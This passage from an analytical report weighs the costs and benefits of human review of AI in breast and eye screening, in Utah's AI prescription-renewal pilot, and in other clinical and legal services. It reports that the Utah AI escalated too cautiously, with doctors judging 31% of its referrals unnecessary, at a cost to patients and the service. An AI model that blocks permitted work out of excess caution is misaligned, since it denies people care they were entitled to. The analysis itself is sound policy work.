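Keeping the last reader remains expensive even at £1.60 per reading, because the readings then make up only £6 of the £41 cost per woman. The rest presumably pays for further tests, treatment and second opinions when the reader and the AI disagree. The calculation still prices those second opinions at £25.11, so it somewhat overstates the cost.

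### When the AI fee cancels the saving

Swedish hospitals pay little for each reading, so the AI fee uses up the money they save on radiologists. Lyth and colleagues simulated 1,000 women who attend screening every two years from age 40 to 74. Two radiologists read the highest-risk 30% of examinations and one reads the rest, as at Linköping University Hospital. This removes 11,810 readings and saves €20,703, but the AI licence costs €20,840, at €1.90 per examination.

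Vargas-Palacios and colleagues get a similar result for the NHS. In their simulation of 100,000 women, replacing one reader with AI at £4.72 per scan saves £4.89 per woman over her lifetime and loses 0.00011 QALY, less than an hour in full health. The AI has a 54% probability of being better value. The programme would break even if the AI cost £5.50 per scan.

These two models suggest that replacing one of two quick readers with AI saves a screening programme little money. It may still be worthwhile where no second reader is available.

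### How much health an extra cancer found is worth

The Swedish design saves €59,320 per 1,000 women overall and gains 10.8 QALYs, but none of the saving comes from screening itself. Lyth and colleagues assume that AI-supported reading finds more cancers early, when they are cheaper to treat.

Lyth and colleagues also tried designs with fewer human readings:

| Swedish design | Saving on screening, compared with double reading | QALYs gained per 1,000 women |
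|---|---|---|
| Two readers for the riskiest 30%, one for the rest | none (€552 more) | 10.8 |
| One reader plus AI for everyone | €8,439 | 8.8 |
| One reader for the riskiest 30%, AI alone for the rest | €29,376 | 5.2 |

Moving from the first design to the last saves about €30,000 on screening but loses 5.6 QALYs. The human readings removed therefore cost about €5,300 per QALY, well below the €50,000 that Lyth and colleagues consider acceptable. In the British model, the last reader costs £1.3 million per QALY. Differences between the designs explain only a small part of the gap.

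Most of the difference is in the health gained from better detection. The first Swedish design gains 57 times as much health per woman as one reader plus AI does in the British model. It finds about eight times as many additional cancers because the women start screening at 40 and attend every time, and the AI system is assumed to find 20% more cancers at each screening. Each additional cancer found also adds about 0.6 QALY in the Swedish model, compared with 0.09 in the British one.

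The Swedish estimate is probably too high. Lyth and colleagues used early results from the MASAI trial and assumed that every additional cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared between screenings. This assumption roughly halves the number of these interval cancers in their model, but MASAI later reported 12% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance.

They may also overstate the harm of the design with the least human reading, which they assume finds 9% fewer cancers. That figure comes from comparing AI alone with two radiologists plus AI, but in this design a radiologist still reads the riskiest images, which contain most of the cancers. If the loss were half as large, the human readings would cost twice as much per QALY, about €11,000, which is still well below the threshold.

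### False alarms and the value of a QALY

In a model of breast cancer screening in Singapore, AI alone costs more than human readers, even though an AI reading costs 5 Singapore dollars (SGD) and a human reading costs SGD 17.50. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* (Goh, Lim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 women over 50 years, with 40% attending screening.

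| Who reads the images | Cancers found | False alarms | Total cost, SGD million | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 343 | 1,761 | 19.18 | – |
| One radiologist plus AI | 349 | 1,225 | 18.86 | 15.9 |
| AI alone | 372 | 4,096 | 20.53 | 72.0 |

Goh and colleagues modelled AI-only screening at a setting that finds more cancers than one radiologist plus AI, but raises 125 additional false alarms for each additional cancer found. The follow-up tests cost more than the radiologist would have.

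Moving from one radiologist plus AI to AI alone costs about SGD 29,700 per QALY gained, so AI alone is the better choice only if a health service is willing to pay more than that for a QALY. Simulations that allow for uncertainty give a higher threshold, between SGD 35,000 and 40,000. AI alone is the best value at the SGD 50,000 threshold Goh and colleagues use, but they still recommend keeping a radiologist because of the biopsies, the anxiety and the lack of evidence on interval cancers.

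In Britain, keeping the last human reader costs money and improves health a little, while in Singapore it saves money but gives up some health. The consensus meeting in ScreenTrustCAD helps to explain this difference, because radiologists there filtered the AI's false alarms and Hill and Roadevin's results for AI alone include that benefit.

Small changes in the false alarm rate also have large effects in Vargas-Palacios and colleagues' model. An AI system that correctly clears 99% of healthy women would be worth up to £8.85 per scan, compared with £5.50 for one that clears 97.3%. Raising the share of cancers it finds by about five percentage points makes almost no difference to its value.

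AI is also poor value when it adds to radiologists' work instead of replacing some of it. Goh and colleagues cite an American model of AI-assisted three-dimensional mammography with an estimated cost of about $303,000 per QALY, close to the British result for two readers plus AI.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, and screening programmes photograph patients' eyes to find the damage before it affects their sight. In hybrid screening for this damage, according to *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a person checks only the images that the AI flags, and the AI clears the rest alone. In the British and Singaporean models of hybrid breast screening, by contrast, the remaining reader looks at every image.

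*Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* (Xie and colleagues) compares the costs of human, hybrid and fully automated screening in Singapore's programme. Human grading cost $77 per patient a year, full automation $66 and the hybrid $62, so the human check in the hybrid saved more than it cost. The difference depended most on how accurately the AI cleared healthy patients, which suggests that graders saved money by stopping needless referrals to specialists.

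Having people review only the images the AI flags does not help patients whose disease the AI misses. Xie and colleagues compared only costs, so their results can't show how much patients' health would improve if people also reviewed the images the AI cleared.

*Is Artificial Intelligence the Cost-Saving Lens to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes an American study by Fuller and colleagues that did estimate QALYs. The study compared two ways of screening low-income patients, automated grading in a primary care clinic and a yearly eye examination. Over five years, automated grading cost $1,597 per patient and produced 4.942 QALYs, while the examination cost $2,083 and produced 4.944. Each additional QALY from the human examination cost about $259,000.

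Part of automation's advantage is that more patients act on the results, which can let a less accurate test do more good. Among patients with sight-threatening disease, 59.4% followed the advice to see an eye specialist after automated grading, compared with 33.8% under the existing arrangement.

### The hospital's costs

A hospital may choose a different arrangement from the one that gives a health service the best value. In *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025) looked for the arrangement that minimizes an American provider's costs, counting missed cancers as lawsuit costs and leaving out QALYs. They tested 18 algorithms from an AI contest on 25,657 mammograms. The cheapest option was delegation, in which the AI clears the lowest-risk mammograms and a radiologist reads the rest. With the best algorithm, delegation cost 17.5% to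 30.1% less than having a radiologist read everything.

This saving also depends on a high price for human work. Ahsen and colleagues charge $167.04 for the radiologist, but that covers the whole mammogram, including the reading. Hologic's *Mammography Coding Guide* (2026) lists Medicare's current rates as $126.89 for a whole screening mammogram and $35.25 for the reading alone. The hospital has to take the images whoever reads them, so delegation can save only the reading fee. If the AI cleared half of the images, correcting the price would reduce the savings to between 7% and 24%.

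The cost assigned to a missed cancer is biased in the other direction. Ahsen and colleagues set it between $756,000 and $1.16 million, based on average malpractice payments, as if every missed cancer led to a payment. A hospital that expected to pay less often would let the AI clear more images, so its own costs are a poor guide to how much human reading patients need.

In Ahsen and colleagues' model, liability rules that make a provider pay more for the AI's mistakes than for a radiologist's can also lead the provider to keep radiologists reading every image, even if the AI performs better.

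### Pricing the review of AI advice

The same method can put a price on reviewing other medical advice. The cost per QALY is

cost of a review ÷ (p × d × QALYs saved per corrected error),

where p is again the AI's error rate and d the catch rate. At the Illinois clinic, a €10 review that catches half of the errors in 2% of treatment plans costs €1,000 per corrected error. At €20,000 per QALY, each correction has to save 0.05 QALY, or 18 days in full health, which seems plausible for a serious mistake. If the AI is wrong in only 0.5% of plans and the psychologist catches 35% of those errors, each correction has to save about three and a half months.

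Nobody knows how much health a reviewer saves by correcting an error in AI medical advice. Breast cancer models can draw on national registries that record survival by stage, yet their estimates of the value of finding a cancer still differ sevenfold. No comparable registry links a wrong treatment plan or chatbot answer to the patient's outcome. For legal and financial advice, a firm can compare the cost per corrected error with the client's average loss instead of using QALYs, but it needs records of those losses.

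A check on the AI's referrals is easier to justify because the savings show up in the budget. Suppose a medical chatbot refers people to a $200 appointment, half of these referrals are unnecessary, and a doctor who reviews each one for $6 stops 30% of the unnecessary ones. Each review saves an average of $30 in appointment costs, before subtracting the $6 fee. Like the graders who look only at flagged eye images, this doctor would not help anyone the chatbot had wrongly told to stay home.

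## Pilots and live services that reduced review in steps

Utah is testing on real patients whether the requirement for a doctor's approval can be removed gradually. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions there under a temporary waiver of the state's licensing rules. At first a doctor approves every renewal, and the plan is to reduce this in stages to a monthly spot check.

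### How the Utah pilot works

The patient names the medicine, uploads an identity document and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The AI looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. The roughly 190 drugs it can renew are mostly for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but they include blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

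The signed contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out three phases:

- Phase one is prior review. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- Phase two is retrospective review. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every renewal after the AI has issued it.
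- Phase three is a sampling audit. Doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

News reports differ on the details. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The contract is more reliable on both points, though the state can amend the plan in writing.

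Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after the launch. In October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described reduced oversight as a future step. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the service by then, or the state wasn't ready to start the next phase. The contract runs for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and allows one extension of up to a year, so the later phases depend on that extension.

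### What full review changed

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor reviewed those cases and usually agreed with the AI. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate.

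Of the AI's 72 renewals per 100 requests, the first doctor questioned six or seven, and both doctors questioned about two. Finding one renewal that both doctors questioned took 33 first reviews and three second ones. If each review took as long as a typical patient message (about $3 of a doctor's time), the reviews cost roughly $109.

This may be worthwhile if the missing blood test would have revealed failing kidneys, but not if the result would have been normal. The published results don't include what the extra information showed, so nobody can convert the 3% into an error rate.

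The 97% figure also favors the AI, because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. Only renewals the first doctor questioned got a second review, so that review could only raise the score. Still, some of the objections probably reflected more than differences in taste. If each doctor had objected to a random 9% of renewals, the second would have agreed with only 9% of the first one's objections. The second doctor agreed with about a third of them, but may have known about the first one's request.

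The AI was more often too careful. Doctors considered 31% of its escalations overly cautious, which amounted to nearly nine in every 100 requests. The state called this welcome in a new system. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would make the service more useful, but the tuned system would no longer be the one the doctors had checked, and under the contract the patient count does not restart after a change.

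All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The company gains if they agree with the AI, because high agreement moves the pilot towards less review. Nobody appears to have measured what share of the AI's errors the reviewers caught, for instance by planting errors. If they noticed only about a third of the problems, as primary care doctors did in the experiment with AI-drafted replies, the true number of problems would be about three times the number they found.

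The state commissioned an independent evaluation but had not published the results by October 2026. Doctronic also plans to publish peer-reviewed studies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reports that Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in the cases where it reported that the AI and doctors disagreed. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The state had no robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of the work of measuring them for later phases.

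### What 250 patients can show

By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would rule out an error rate above about 1.2%, and the same result for the 1,000 patients in phase two would lower that limit to 0.3%. But the early results were not perfect, and if two doctors questioned 3% of the first 250 renewals (seven or eight cases), the true rate could still be above 5%.

With about 190 drugs and 250 patients, phase one averages little more than one patient per drug. If the AI mishandled a drug that 1% of patients take, the error would affect only two or three people in phase one.

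Doctronic's contract lists the measures the company must report, such as agreement between the AI and doctors, but sets no minimum scores. In its agreement with Legion, another company whose AI renews prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Legion could pass with four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. With those results, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 3.7% based on the first group, or 1.6% based on the second alone.

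Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail this test, but another doctor might fail it too. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. If two doctors agree on only about nine renewals in ten, a 98% pass mark mostly tests whether the reviewer is inclined to approve. A better test would have independent doctors settle each disagreement, using the missing laboratory results, and count only the renewals that turned out to be wrong.

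Phase three has the same weakness as the chart quotas for nurse practitioners, because it sets the number of checks at 5% to 10% of renewals. A service with 200 renewals a month would need only 10 to 20 checks, and finding no errors in 20 checks can't rule out an error rate of 15%. A service with 100,000 renewals a month would need 5,000 to 10,000 checks.

### What each phase costs

Doctors' time for phases one and two costs only $3,750 in total, at $3 for one review of each of the 1,250 patients. The state told the medical board that it had about 40 new pilot proposals. Reviewing 1,250 cases for each would cost about $150,000 in total.

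The permanent costs matter more for a $4 service. When the AI declined to recommend a renewal, the patient got a telehealth appointment with a human doctor, according to Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). At nine minutes and $2 a minute, each appointment costs $18 in labour. The table shows the cost of 100 requests if Doctronic pays for the appointments.

| Arrangement | Checking the AI's renewals | Appointments | Total per request |
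|---|---|---|---|
| Every renewal checked | $216 | $504 | $7.20 |
| 10% of renewals checked | $22 | $504 | $5.26 |
| 10% checked and no overly cautious escalations | $24 | $348 | $3.72 |

Cutting review to a 10% sample would not by itself bring the labour cost below the $4 fee. Doctronic would also have to stop the unnecessary escalations, which cost almost as much as the reviews it hopes to drop. The company can instead charge patients for the appointment, as it does for its ordinary $39 video visits, but some patients would then pay about ten times the advertised fee because the AI was too cautious.

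The order of the phases makes sense for renewals. A renewal continues a treatment the patient already takes, so a doctor who finds a mistake two days later can usually call before much harm is done. Retrospective review is therefore much safer here than for a chatbot that tells someone to stop a medicine. Blood thinners are an exception, because a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer could bleed within those two days.

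### The dispute over the pilot

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which the doctor reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and checks that the drug still works. Without these checks, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for years. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that when he sees patients after six months, their medical histories have often changed.

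The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical specialists had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still checking every renewal, so care already met the usual standard. They could also cancel the pilot at any time. This answers the worry about patients in phase one, but the board's objection is stronger for the later phases, when patients would get renewals that no doctor had approved. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

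The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, objected to those later phases. It argued that agreement rates alone can't establish safety, and that an evaluation should also look for important problems the AI missed and for worse results among disadvantaged patients (American College of Physicians (2026)). It also warned of automation bias and wanted the board to oppose unreviewed renewals until independent evidence supports them. The consumer group Public Citizen made the related complaint that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous" (Public Citizen (2026)).

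The college is right about agreement rates, because the reviewing doctors in Utah judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent diagnosis of kidney disease, the AI and the doctor would both miss it and agree. The experiments on catch rates suggest that reviewers help most when they know something the AI does not, and phase one gives them little extra information.

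A May memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) discusses this problem. A full medical record can contain blood tests, hospital discharge notes and diagnoses that the pharmacy database lacks. But the office notes that ordinary renewals are often based on little information too. In many practices, a covering doctor approves a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. Requiring full records would also exclude patients with no regular doctor, who made up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate and may need the service most.

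The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, but not require either. I find the comparison with ordinary practice fair but incomplete. By the memorandum's own account, missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

For the riskier drugs, the office proposed putting some human review back:

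- Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, should come off the list.
- Patients on three blood thinners should answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and have a doctor's review twice a year after that.
- Patients who take prednisone long term should see a doctor after 60 days and then every three months.
- Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and see a doctor after 90 days.

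This is selective review by type of drug, and it gives the doctor new information from a visit or a blood test. These checks will probably protect patients better than a second look at the AI's questionnaire. They cost more, but only some patients need them.

### Who answers for a renewal

If doctors stop approving renewals, injured patients need someone else to hold responsible. The contract still lets them sue Doctronic. In it, the state also agreed not to discipline a doctor named on the prescription who relies on the AI and has no contact with the patient. That doctor's signature then provides little of the accountability that supporters of sign-off want from it.

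Doctronic's terms of service widened the gap. According to the May memorandum, the company claimed in them that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals, and the state later listed clearer liability terms among its improvements to the pilot.

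A $200 cap would have given Doctronic little reason to check its renewals just when doctors were due to stop reviewing them. The waiver should have been removed before the first patient enrolled.

Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget. The state's programme is already moving to harder tasks. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's. Nolla's covers first prescriptions for acne, according to Yesil. An error there would start a patient on a wrong treatment rather than continue an old one.

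### A doctor watching every chat

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used much closer oversight when they tried the diagnostic chatbot AMIE in a real clinic. A hundred patients described their symptoms to AMIE by text before an appointment. A doctor watched each chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger, but this was never necessary. The patients then saw a clinician as usual, so AMIE did not decide anyone's treatment. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, but the clinicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective.

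Live monitoring is the most expensive form of oversight because the doctor has to stay for the whole conversation, including the pauses while the patient types. Watching a 20-minute chat costs $40, compared with $6 for a three-minute check of the finished answer. A doctor who reviews finished cases, as in the simulated g-AMIE study, can also read them in batches, but only a live monitor can step in during the chat, for instance if a patient mentions suicide. Live monitoring made sense for a first trial with real patients, but the clinic was paying for a doctor to watch the chat and another clinician for the appointment.

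The absence of safety stops is evidence only against common dangers. A hundred chats without a stop can't rule out a stop rate of 3%. If one chat in 1,000 put a patient in danger, there would be a 90% chance that none of the 100 did. Ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 chats without a stop, or 1,000 hours of a doctor's time at 20 minutes per chat. A doctor might also let a chat continue despite a wrong diagnosis, since the patient was about to see a clinician who could correct it.

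### Doctors who overrule the AI at K Health

At Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care service in California, an AI system made by K Health interviews patients and suggests a diagnosis and treatment. A doctor then sees each patient by video and makes every decision. Dan Zeltzer and colleagues compared the AI's suggestions with the doctors' decisions in 461 visits from 2024, in a study that K Health funded.

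The AI's recommendations matched the treating doctors' decisions in 57% of visits. Experienced doctors who read the records rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the treating doctors' decisions as optimal in 67%. They considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful. They judged the AI's recommendation better in 21% of visits and the treating doctor's decision better in 11%.

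These doctors did far more than the reviewers in Utah, yet their decisions were worse than the AI's suggestions about twice as often as they were better. That isn't quite a spoil rate, because nobody knows how many of the doctors read the AI's suggestion before deciding. If many ignored it, the study compares two independent opinions. The AI also made suggestions only when it was confident enough, so the results don't cover the cases where a doctor was probably most useful. The raters judged the decisions from records, and the study did not track whether the patients recovered.

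K Health's arrangement is hard to make cheaper without changing the doctor's role, because the patient pays for a full consultation and the AI's interview at best shortens it. The results would support an experiment with simple complaints, such as urinary infections with typical symptoms, in which the AI treats a random half of patients alone and the other half still see a doctor.

### AI that checks the clinician at Penda Health

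Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, reverses the roles. Its clinicians see the patients and make the decisions, while a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads their notes during the visit. The tool shows a green light if it finds no concern, yellow for an optional suggestion, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician has to look at.

Robert Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in 2025. Independent doctors who rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. In that group, 3.8% of patients said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

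The clinicians did not act on every warning. At first, those who could see the red lights left about as many problems unresolved as those who could not. After Penda coached its staff and tracked their responses, the share of visits that ended with a red light fell to about 20%, compared with 40% in the group without the tool. Penda had to manage its clinicians' attention even though the AI did the reviewing and they only had to respond.

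An AI check of this kind costs very little per visit, like the alerts in the German mammography study. It makes an existing consultation safer, but the clinic still has to pay the clinician, so it can't help a patient who has no clinician to see. A clinic whose staff make fewer mistakes may also gain less and see more false warnings.

### Garfield AI and its regulator's conditions

At least one legal service was designed to reduce its review in steps. Garfield AI, which England's Solicitors Regulation Authority approved in 2025, was the first law firm there to offer its services through AI. It helps people and small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first reminder letter to the documents for a small claims hearing.

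The regulator did not require a solicitor to approve each document indefinitely. It approved the firm on the basis that:

- the AI does not propose case law, where invented citations are a known danger;
- the client approves each step before the system takes it;
- named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces;
- the firm has procedures for checking quality, protecting confidentiality and avoiding conflicts of interest.

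Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every output at first and later only a sample. The regulator gave no figures in its announcement for how often a solicitor changes the AI's drafts or whether clients get their money, so the service shows that a legal regulator will accept this design but does not yet show whether it works.

The firm's prices leave little time for a solicitor to review each letter. It launched with reminder letters at £2, and if a solicitor's time costs £60 an hour, that pays for two minutes, with nothing left for the software. The ban on case law prevents the errors that would take longest to check, and the client usually knows better than any solicitor whether the invoice is genuine and how much of it is still unpaid. A debtor who disputes the claim can also answer it in court. Someone who asks an AI to draft a will has none of these protections,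 because the people who could spot a mistake may not read the will until the client has died.
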